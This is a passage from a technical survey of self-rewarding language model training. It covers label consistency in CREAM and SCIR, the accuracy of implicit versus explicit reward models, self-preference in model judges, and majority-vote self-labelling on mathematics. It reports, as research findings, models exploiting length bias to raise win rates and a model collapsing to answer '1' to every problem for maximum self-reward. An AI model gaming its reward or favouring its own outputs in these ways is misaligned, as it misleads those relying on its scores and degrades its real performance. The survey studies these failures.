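A model that always prefers the longer answer will rank the same five answers in the same order every round. Its consistency rate is 1, so CREAM would train on its labels at full strength. Comparing rankings can expose arbitrary choices between equally good answers, because those choices tend to change from round to round, but not a stable bias. By Lambert's rule of thumb, labels from models have low noise and high bias, so CREAM checks for noise, the smaller of the two problems.

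The two rankings are also not independent, because the current model trained on labels that the previous one made. Wang and colleagues themselves use this fact to argue that the consistency rate will almost never approach zero. Softening the labels also raises consistency directly, because a policy that changes less will agree more with its predecessor, and one that learned nothing would score 1.

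The group tested the labellers' accuracy on pairs of self-generated answers with known correct rankings, and on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners. CREAM was more accurate than the plain loop on both, but its accuracy never exceeded about 70%, which the group concedes is unsatisfactory. A consistency rate of 0.92 softens the labels as if about 8% of them were wrong, while the measured error rate was at least 30%. This gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the consistency rate covers all pairs and training uses only the best and worst answers.

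When the group used the external reward model instead of the previous model as the second ranker in the first round, Llama 2's average was 50.2 rather than 48.8. Llama 3's average barely changed (81.6 against 81.7). A model's agreement with its earlier version seems to be a usable signal if the model already ranks fairly well, but a poor one for weaker models, which need the most help.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate the labels have to be. They ran a self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B on safety prompts, using GPT-5 as the outside standard. At the start, the model's judgments of its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and GPT-5 approved of 89.9% of the answers. Three rounds of training raised the approval rate to 92.2%.

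The group then deliberately flipped a set share of the correct labels. Flipping 5% lowered the starting agreement to about 81% and left a gain of only 0.3 points. Flipping 15% lowered it to 72%, and the approval rate fell by 13.3 points over three rounds. When they instead corrected some of the model's wrong labels, the rate rose as high as 95.6%.

A control run with a frozen judge separated the direct harm of bad labels from the harm that the loop adds. Both runs shared the same first update. After that update, at 72% starting agreement, the approval rate dropped another 12.8 points when the policy kept judging itself, but only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Nearly all of the later damage came from letting the judge change along with the policy, so errors grew from round to round.

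The exact threshold may not apply to CREAM, because Zhu and colleagues measured verdicts on single answers, while CREAM ranks pairs. They also found that the threshold varies with the model and the task. The flips in their study were random, whereas a biased judge errs in the same direction every time.

### Making two labellers agree in SCIR

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, checked whether a model's written grades and its implicit rewards give the same labels. They trained Mistral 7B for three rounds with rubric grades. In successive rounds, the two kinds of label conflicted on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs, and on 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% of pairs from the previous round.

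With only two possible labels, coin flips would also conflict half the time. Suppose the two labellers have accuracies a and b and make their errors independently. The chance that they agree is then

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

This equals one half only if a or b is one half, so on that assumption at least one labeller did no better than chance. It was probably the rubric judge, since Zhou and colleagues found that it got only about 50% of RewardBench pairs right, or 60% when they started from the stronger Mistral 7B Instruct.

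SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards) trains the two labellers to agree and applies DPO only to pairs on which they already agree. The policy generates the answers at the start of each round, but SCIR recomputes the labels at every training step, so the labels change as the model changes.

The judge in SCIR sees both answers and names the better one. SCIR uses the probability the judge gives to each choice, rather than a written grade, and averages it over two prompts and both orders of the answers. A second labeller uses the implicit rewards to compute the same probabilities. If either labeller is more than 70% confident in its choice, the loss pulls the other towards it. A further term rewards confident predictions, because otherwise the two could agree perfectly by both predicting 50%.

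For a pair with P = 0.8 and Q = 0.4, the implicit reward is confident enough to act as a teacher and the judge is not, so training moves Q towards 0.8. The pair stays out of DPO until Q passes 0.5. If the implicit reward is wrong, training passes the error to the judge, and DPO then reinforces it. CREAM responds to disagreement by making labels less certain, while SCIR trains the labellers to agree and makes both more certain.

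The table gives results for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2. The first four columns are length-controlled win rates in percent, and the last gives the mean answer length in characters before and after training.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric labels | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 | 965 to 1,192 |
| Implicit-reward labels | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 | 952 to 1,390 |
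| External reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 | 945 to 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 | 953 to 1,941 |

SCIR gained 14 points, far more than any other method, although its answers also doubled in length. On Mistral 7B Instruct it rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. The rubric loop on that model is a clear case of length exploitation. Its raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% as its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, but its length-controlled win rate rose only half a point, to 24.0%. SCIR subtracts a length penalty from the judge's scores in later rounds, and its answers on that model reached only 2,161 characters. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed under any method.

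Some of SCIR's lead may come from its judging prompt and its judge's training data rather than from agreement. One of its two judging prompts is the prompt that AlpacaEval gives to its judge, so the policy trained on verdicts produced with the benchmark's own prompt. The rubric loop instead used the five-point rubric from Yuan and colleagues. SCIR's judge also learned from 500 human-ranked pairs in the format it would later use, whereas the rubric judge learned from scores written by Llama 3 70B and filtered using human rankings.

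The ablations leave the role of agreement unclear. The group repeated the third round, which had raised the win rate from 18.49% to 24.92%, with one component missing each time. The model reached 22.69% without the agreement loss, and 22.43% with the agreement loss but no DPO on the agreed pairs. Either component could therefore produce about four points of the gain without the other. The group attributes the second result to the agreement loss also training the implicit rewards, as DPO does. No run applied DPO to all pairs, so the separate effect of keeping only the agreed pairs is unknown.

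Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that agreement tracks accuracy. On RewardBench, the labels that the two labellers agreed on were correct more often than either labeller's own labels, both in SCIR and in the rubric loop. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the accuracy of agreed labels rose over the rounds under SCIR and fell in the rubric loop. It should not have risen under SCIR if the two labellers had just been converging on shared mistakes. The test is limited because each method's accuracy covers only the pairs for which it gave a valid label, and because RewardBench's answers don't come from the policy.

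SCIR therefore only partly answers the objection to CREAM. Two different ways of scoring are a better check than two versions of the same score. If one labeller is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are right 78% of the time. But both labellers belong to one model, and if both favour long answers, they will agree on the long answer whether or not it is better. The agreement loss then removes much of the independence that made the check useful. As the two labellers converge, almost every pair passes the filter, so passing becomes weaker evidence that a label is right.

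*ConsistRM* (2026) extends this idea by training a model judge on labels that combine its repeated verdicts on a pair with the labels it gave that pair in earlier iterations. The judge gets a reward whenever a new verdict matches the combined label, so it also gets rewarded for mistakes it makes consistently.

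## Controlled tests of label accuracy

Checking whether a model's labels are correct, and not just consistent, requires an outside standard. The results are easiest to interpret when the test is run before training on the labels changes the model. Researchers have run such tests on both implicit rewards and model judges. Tests of implicit rewards measure how often the higher-scoring answer is the one that a person or a stronger model preferred. Most tests of model judges measure only whether a judge favours its own writing.

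### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of the same model on the same preference pairs. They trained one as an explicit reward model and the other with DPO, using the DPO model's implicit reward as its score. They ran this comparison on Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, with three random seeds and three training sets: UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preference labels. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training set and on pairs from five other datasets.

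The table averages the accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training set.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Pairs from other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

The two scores were equally accurate on data that resembled the training data. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. But both kinds of model lost more than ten points on those datasets, so the choice between them mattered much less than whether the test pairs resembled the training pairs.

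There were exceptions on individual datasets. Gemma 2B's implicit reward, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, was about one percentage point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. The implicit reward did worst when the test data differed greatly from the training data. For example, when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Chatbot Arena, it was 62.6% accurate, compared with 67.4% for the explicit model.

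Pairs from another dataset differ in both their prompts and their answers, so the group also tested each change separately. To test new answers, they had two versions of Llama 3 8B answer the UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 label the results. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. Gemma 2B's explicit model did better in both tests.

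The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues first trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds on new prompts. The win rate reached 13.9% when the explicit model labelled the answers and 11.1% when the implicit reward did. Their procedure had no length penalty. DICE's implicit reward also achieved very little without one, so length bias could explain part of the gap.

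### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap. Yong Lin was also the first author of the earlier study. The group trained six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, on the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using three seeds for each model.

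They also trained a third kind of scorer, which is close to a model judge. Its input is a question, an answer, and then a request to say whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Unlike the judge that Yuan and colleagues trained, it uses no rubric and writes no justification.

The test answers came from held-out UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased these answers, keeping the meaning but changing as many words as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. The pairs kept their original labels. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found one that changed the meaning. To test new subjects, they used the mathematics and code pairs in RewardBench and a separate set of mathematics pairs, RewardMATH. Each test had 200 pairs, and the table gives the mean accuracy across models and seeds.

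| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Trained yes/no judge | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

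The yes/no judge beat the implicit reward on all four sets of chat pairs. DICE compared implicit rewards only with an untrained judge, so this is evidence that training a judge on the same labels can reverse DICE's result.

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are more sensitive to wording, but the paraphrasing result in this table supports that less than it first appears to. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, so the gap between them hardly changed, and translation narrowed it. They argue that the ordinary test pairs already differ from the training pairs in wording, though they are similar in meaning. This would explain why the gap existed before paraphrasing, but not why Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data. Lin's group trained on far more pairs, which may have covered more of the wording in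 the test, although neither study varied the amount of training data to find out.

The evidence is stronger when the models train on mathematics. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the explicit model and the implicit reward both got 97% of the held-out pairs right. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in a different style, the explicit model got 98.8% right and the implicit reward got 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

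In tests on new subjects, Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward, with UltraFeedback training, scored 22 points higher than the explicit model on RewardBench mathematics and almost 8 points higher on code, and tied with it on RewardMATH. They leave the reason to future work. The advantage isn't consistent between studies. On RewardBench's reasoning section, which combines mathematics and code, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward of a Gemma 2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7%, against 83.0% for the explicit model. When they trained on Chatbot Arena votes instead, the implicit reward was ahead, 73.6% to 62.0%. These differences make it hard to predict which scorer will do better on a subject that the training pairs did not cover.

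The mathematics and code results depend on few examples. At 65% accuracy, a test with 200 pairs has a standard error of 3.4 points, and running more models on the same 200 pairs doesn't remove all of that error. Sampling error could explain the three-point gap in French, but not the gaps of ten points or more.

### Why the exact words matter

Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by working out how training on one pair changes the score of an answer the model has never seen. For an explicit reward model, the language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, and the score is the product of h and a learned vector. If training updates only this learned vector, one step on a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r changes the score of a new answer ȳ in proportion to

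$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big[h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big]$$

The new answer's score rises if its vector is more similar to the chosen answer's vector than to the rejected answer's. These vectors largely represent meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should also score higher.

The implicit reward is built from the probabilities of individual tokens. The corresponding calculation compares every token a in the new answer with every token b in the training answer. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities at b's position in the training answer, and q its probabilities at a's position in the new answer. Each comparison gets the weight

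$$\rho(a,b) = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The weight is then multiplied by the similarity of the two contexts. Comparisons with the chosen answer add to the new answer's reward, and comparisons with the rejected answer subtract from it.

Suppose that at both positions the model gives "sure" and "absolutely" a 50% chance each, and that the chosen answer used "sure". If the new answer also uses "sure", the weight is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If it uses "absolutely", the weight is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, so training on "sure" lowers the reward of an answer that says the same thing with "absolutely". This happens because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. Making one word more likely makes the alternatives less likely, and the most likely alternatives are often synonyms. The effect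 is reversed for the rejected answer, where making "no" less likely can make "nope" more likely.

The group tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers all expressed agreement in one of four fixed phrases, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement in one of four others. After training, the explicit models and the implicit rewards both ranked these phrases perfectly, even on new prompts. The group then reworded the phrases without changing their meanings, using versions such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards score the wrong answer higher when the wording changed, as the calculation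 predicts.

The derivation assumes that only the model's last layer learns, but the pattern still appeared in the experiments, where every layer learned. The agreement test is an extreme case, though, with eight short phrases repeated over 80 training prompts. Real preference data should produce a much weaker effect because long answers share many common words, and the 58% accuracy on paraphrased UltraFeedback answers suggests that it does.

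### Whether judging requires generating

Some researchers had suggested instead that a harder task might explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy. An implicit reward comes from the probabilities of a model that also writes answers, so giving a good answer a high reward means making the model more likely to write it. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, which on many tasks is much easier than writing correct ones.

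Razin and colleagues prove that this argument fails, because the implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is. To give correct answers a reward δ higher than that of incorrect ones, the policy needs to raise their probability by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4. If the original model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model could rank every pair correctly while having only about a seven-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

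They confirmed this using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard in large networks. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The same policy produced no valid routes when it had to write one for each training and test network.

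This shows that a policy can judge well without being able to generate. Difficulty in generating may still contribute to errors in ordinary text, where right and wrong answers are not so cleanly separated. The group also tested two other possible causes of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B, by removing the reference model from the implicit reward and by letting the explicit model use the vectors for every token of the answer. Neither change eliminated the gap.

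### The model's own answers

The tests so far used answers written by other models. In self-labelling, the policy scores its own answers, and Chen and colleagues tested DICE's implicit reward on exactly those. They took 500 pairs from Zephyr's first round of self-labelling and had GPT-4o say which answer was better. They then compared three scorers with GPT-4o's choices:

| Scorer | Preference pairs used for training | Agreement with GPT-4o |
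|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's implicit reward | about 60,000 | 69.8% |
| Explicit model, same starting model and data | about 60,000 | 62.4% |
| Explicit model from outside the group | 555,000 | 65.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the implicit reward's 7.4-point lead over the model trained on the same data is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its 4.2-point lead over the larger model could easily be chance. All three scorers judged the same pairs, so some of their errors probably cancel, which would make both comparisons a little more precise than this calculation assumes.

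This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who tested the same starting model after training on the same dataset. Its implicit reward and the explicit model were almost equally accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (81.7% and 81.6%), and the implicit reward was 2.8 points less accurate on other datasets. But the two studies tested different answers, so both results can be correct. Chen and colleagues interpret their result this way, arguing that the implicit reward has an advantage on text the policy wrote, while explicit models do better over a wider range of tasks when they have plenty of training data.

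Razin and colleagues' explanation could account for such an advantage, though nobody has tested this directly. A policy writes its answers with words and phrases to which it assigns high probability, and DPO has adjusted the probabilities of those same phrases. A good answer is therefore less likely to be worded in a way that the implicit reward was not trained to score highly.

The choice of pairs may also have favoured the implicit reward. DICE built each pair from the answers its implicit reward ranked highest and lowest out of 16, so most test pairs had a wide gap in that score. If two scorers are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the second will often give a smaller gap on pairs chosen for a large gap in the first's scores, and will get more of them wrong. An explicit model would probably look better on pairs made from the answers it scored highest and lowest. A fairer test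 would draw two of the 16 answers at random.

GPT-4o is also a debatable standard here because it may share preferences with GPT-4, which comes from the same company and supplied the labels in UltraFeedback. This affects the comparison with the larger explicit model, which learned from other data, more than the comparison with the model trained on UltraFeedback.

Even if the 69.8% figure is accurate, it only describes the first round, when DICE's score still measures the effect of the seed labels. No comparable test covers the later rounds. The closest evidence is from CREAM, whose labels never rose much above 70% accuracy on self-generated answers. External reward models also produced better policies than plain implicit rewards in the CREAM and SCIR papers, though not in the SPA paper.

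### Whether judges favour their own writing

Most audits of model judges test for *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to choose its own answers over equally good answers by others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote them.

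All three models favoured their own summaries. The group had no human ratings of which summary in each pair was better, but it could still detect bias by comparing the models' judgments. If two models agreed about a pair, the probabilities they gave their own summaries would add up to 100%. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own a 60% chance, the total would be 130%, so at least one model must be favouring its own summary. The actual totals were above 100% for every pair of models.

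The judges also reversed some of their choices when the two summaries swapped places. GPT-4 did so in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Labels from Llama 2, the weakest judge, therefore depended mostly on which summary came first.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that language models acting as judges favour their own summaries because they recognise them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. When the researchers attached false source labels, in one of the two news datasets GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, but the effect wasn't clear in the other. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove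 that recognition causes the preference.

### Whether the favoured answers are better

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Eleven models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each judged its own answers against those of the same seven opponents.

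Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. To see whether models were justified in preferring their own answers, the group looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. When the strongest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct in over 95% of cases.

That figure mostly reflects how often the models were right. A judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either one, would also score 95% if its answers were correct in 95% of these pairs. Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right are more informative. Qwen 2.5 72B still chose its own answer in 86% of those cases in mathematics and 73% in factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to be worse at noticing the ones they did make. Chen and colleagues found that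 judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that such results don't demonstrate self-preference, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. They repeated four earlier audits with an added control. Whenever the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with another model's answer that had lost to the same opponent, and measured how likely the judge was to choose the replacement. They define self-preference as how much more likely the judge was to choose its own answer than the replacement.

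The table shows a few of their results. The first column of figures is the average probability the judge gave to its own inferior answer, and the second is that probability minus the control.

| Judge and task | Own inferior answer | After subtracting the control | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
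| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, AlpacaEval | 41.4% | −2.3 points | 1,370 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

Overall, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summary than an inferior summary from another source. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

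Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 2.5 72B kept about a third of its measured self-preference on mathematics and factual questions, although the mathematics result is based on only 20 mistakes. Larger models often kept more of the bias than smaller ones. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference in some models but seemed to increase it in the Qwen family.

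### When the model wrote every answer

In self-labelling, the model wrote every answer it compares, which removes the part of the bias that was left after Roytburg and colleagues subtracted their control. But the larger part, which they attribute to judges that can't tell which answer is better, doesn't depend on who wrote the answers, so it still applies fully. It is likely to be worst on prompts that the policy can't answer well, where accurate labels would help most.

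A related bias can remain even when every answer has the same author. Chen and colleagues note that self-preference can be defined more broadly as favouring text that resembles the judge's own. A judge may favour the answers that are most typical of a policy, meaning those the policy gives a higher probability or writes something like more often.

Suppose a policy answers a history question 16 times, giving the wrong date in 12 answers and the right one in 4. A judge that favours typical answers will tend to choose the wrong date, and training on that label will make the wrong date more common in the next round. If the 12 answers had been right, the same bias would have improved the policy. The effect of the bias therefore depends on whether the policy's usual answer is correct, which can't be determined from the judge's own preferences. Checking consistency between rounds wouldn't expose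 the bias either, because typical answers tend to stay typical.

None of these audits measured whether the judge favours typical text, since they all compared the judge's answers with someone else's. Measuring this would require pairs of answers from one model, an outside ranking of each pair, and the probability the model gives to each answer. If the judge erred mainly by choosing the more probable answer, it would be favouring typical text. The test would need to control for length, because a longer answer usually has a lower total probability.

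The implicit reward should be less prone to this bias, because it measures only how much training changed an answer's probability. When SPA's labeller instead chose the more probable, and so more typical, of two answers, training on its labels still raised the win rate somewhat compared with not training on the new answers, at least on SPA's prompts. Labels from the implicit reward raised it more.

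## Self-labelling on problems with known answers

Several groups have trained models on mathematics problems to prefer whatever answer they give most often. This closely resembles the case of the policy that gives a wrong date in 12 of its 16 answers. Mathematics is the clearest test of whether errors in self-made labels reinforce themselves, because each problem has one correct answer. Researchers can train a model on its own labels without showing it the true answers, and use those answers to count how many labels were right at any stage.

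### Labelling by majority vote

The policy answers the same problem several times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label. Developers already used this voting to get better answers from finished models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), choosing the most common of 40 answers raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

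Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. With nine votes, the label is right if at least five of them are:

$$P(\text{label right}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine independent answers is right about 73% of the time, and if the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right about 27% of the time. With 65 votes, the figures become roughly 95% and 5%. More votes make the label more likely to match the model's usual answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, half the labels would be right, the same share as for single answers.

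Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so voting can pick the right one even when most of the model's answers are wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time will usually still produce the right label if its mistakes are spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each. But if one wrong answer makes up 40% of its answers, that answer will usually win the vote.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by sampling too few answers from errors caused by a wrong majority. Its method reduces the harm from only the first kind, because the second generally can't be identified without outside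 supervision.

### Preference pairs from votes

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, made preference pairs for DPO by treating a model's repeated answers to a problem as votes. They had the base version of Llama 3 8B respond to each problem eight times, then chose a response with the most common answer and rejected one with the least common. In the first round, they kept a problem only if at least half of the responses gave the most common answer.

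They also weighted each pair's loss by its margin in votes. If the chosen answer has six of eight votes and the rejected one has one, the loss is multiplied by 5/8. In the first round, this weighting added 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Starting model, majority of eight answers | 51.8 | 18.2 |
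| Trained on votes, round 1 | 61.0 | 17.4 |
| Trained on votes, round 2 | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Trained on an external reward model's labels, round 2 | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Trained on true answers, round 2 | 64.3 | 20.3 |

After two rounds, training on votes came within a point of training on true answers, and the model's single answers were more accurate than the starting model's majority votes. But the group still used true answers to choose the settings and the checkpoint, holding back about 800 problems from each dataset for this.

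The vote threshold was one of those settings. On MATH, requiring only a tenth of the votes gave 6,700 pairs, in which the chosen answer was right 18 percentage points more often than the rejected one, and the trained model scored 15.4%. Requiring half the votes gave 1,800 pairs, a difference of 57 points and a score of 17.4%. Requiring 70% gave 700 pairs and a difference of 68 points, but the score fell to 14.8%, probably because too little data was left.

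The second round raised the accuracy of single answers but not of majority votes. The accuracy of the majority vote over eight answers fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. Prasad and colleagues report minimal gains from a third round, whose labels would have come from votes that were no longer getting more accurate.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with no published solutions. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly more than Llama 3 70B solved. Most of the improvement was on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 2.5% in the first round and did not rise further.

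### When the self-assigned reward rises and accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the voting loop for much longer and updated the labels at every step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 16 problems at a time with 32 answers to each. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer and 0 if it didn't.

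They used reinforcement learning on these rewards instead of preference pairs. Each answer's value is its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. If 20 answers agree, each of those gets a value of +0.39 and each of the other 12 gets −0.65. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all 32 agree, every value is zero and the problem has no further effect.

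At first, self-labelling worked about as well as training on true answers. Accuracy on competition problems outside the training data roughly doubled at its peak with each of the three training sets. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, before the model had gone through the dataset once. At that point, the model reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. On the easier MATH problems, the decline began only after more than two passes through the data.

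The model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both rose sharply just as its accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, it answered "1" to every problem, along with a few unrelated words. It received the maximum reward because all 32 answers were identical and the reward didn't depend on the problem. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.001 was too small to prevent the collapse.

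*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered "0" regardless of the question. When asked how to make a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose but still gave 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so training could change the final answer without removing the model's ability to work out the right one.

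*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether the collapse came from wrong labels or from the training procedure by comparing ordinary majority-vote training with a run that left out every wrong label. Leaving them out stabilised performance. In the ordinary run, label accuracy fell continually before performance dropped sharply. Wrong labels therefore seem to be the main cause, and each round of training on them made the next labels worse. The researchers needed the true answers to know which labels to leave out.

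### Training on the test questions themselves

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train a model on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then measured its accuracy on the same questions. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the model trains on 32 of the 64 answers.

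On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems that year, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or about eight more problems. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. But on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Voting may work less well on multiple-choice questions because wrong answers are split among only three options. Larger Qwen models gained up to 4.9 points on GPQA.

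Weaker models improved less on the hardest problems. Mistral Nemo's accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME but rose from 15.4% to 24.8% on the easier AMC competition. When a model almost never finds the right answer, that answer has little chance of winning the vote.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the AIME 2024 questions and saw no collapse. For nearly every problem, the model settled on one answer, so the votes became unanimous and training had almost nothing left to change. They suspect that a large training set makes collapse more likely because training on new problems keeps rewarding agreement, until the model learns to give them all the same answer.

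### How long the signal stays useful

The most systematic test is by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards answers that a program can check). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, on DAPO with five self-assigned rewards. One was majority voting, and the other four measured the model's confidence in its own text. All five raised accuracy at first but later lowered it.

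The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, because each added token lowers that probability. This is the opposite of the length bias in DICE. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token produced repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Majority voting and a fifth measure, self-certainty, deteriorated most slowly. The group tuned four settings for each reward and then combined the most stable choices, but accuracy still collapsed at about 1,000 steps.

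In 600-step runs with majority voting, performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the same problems doesn't by itself explain the collapse, because a run with 32 problems went through them about 600 times, while the largest run, with 16,384, made little more than one pass. The model trained on 32 problems also ended about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512.

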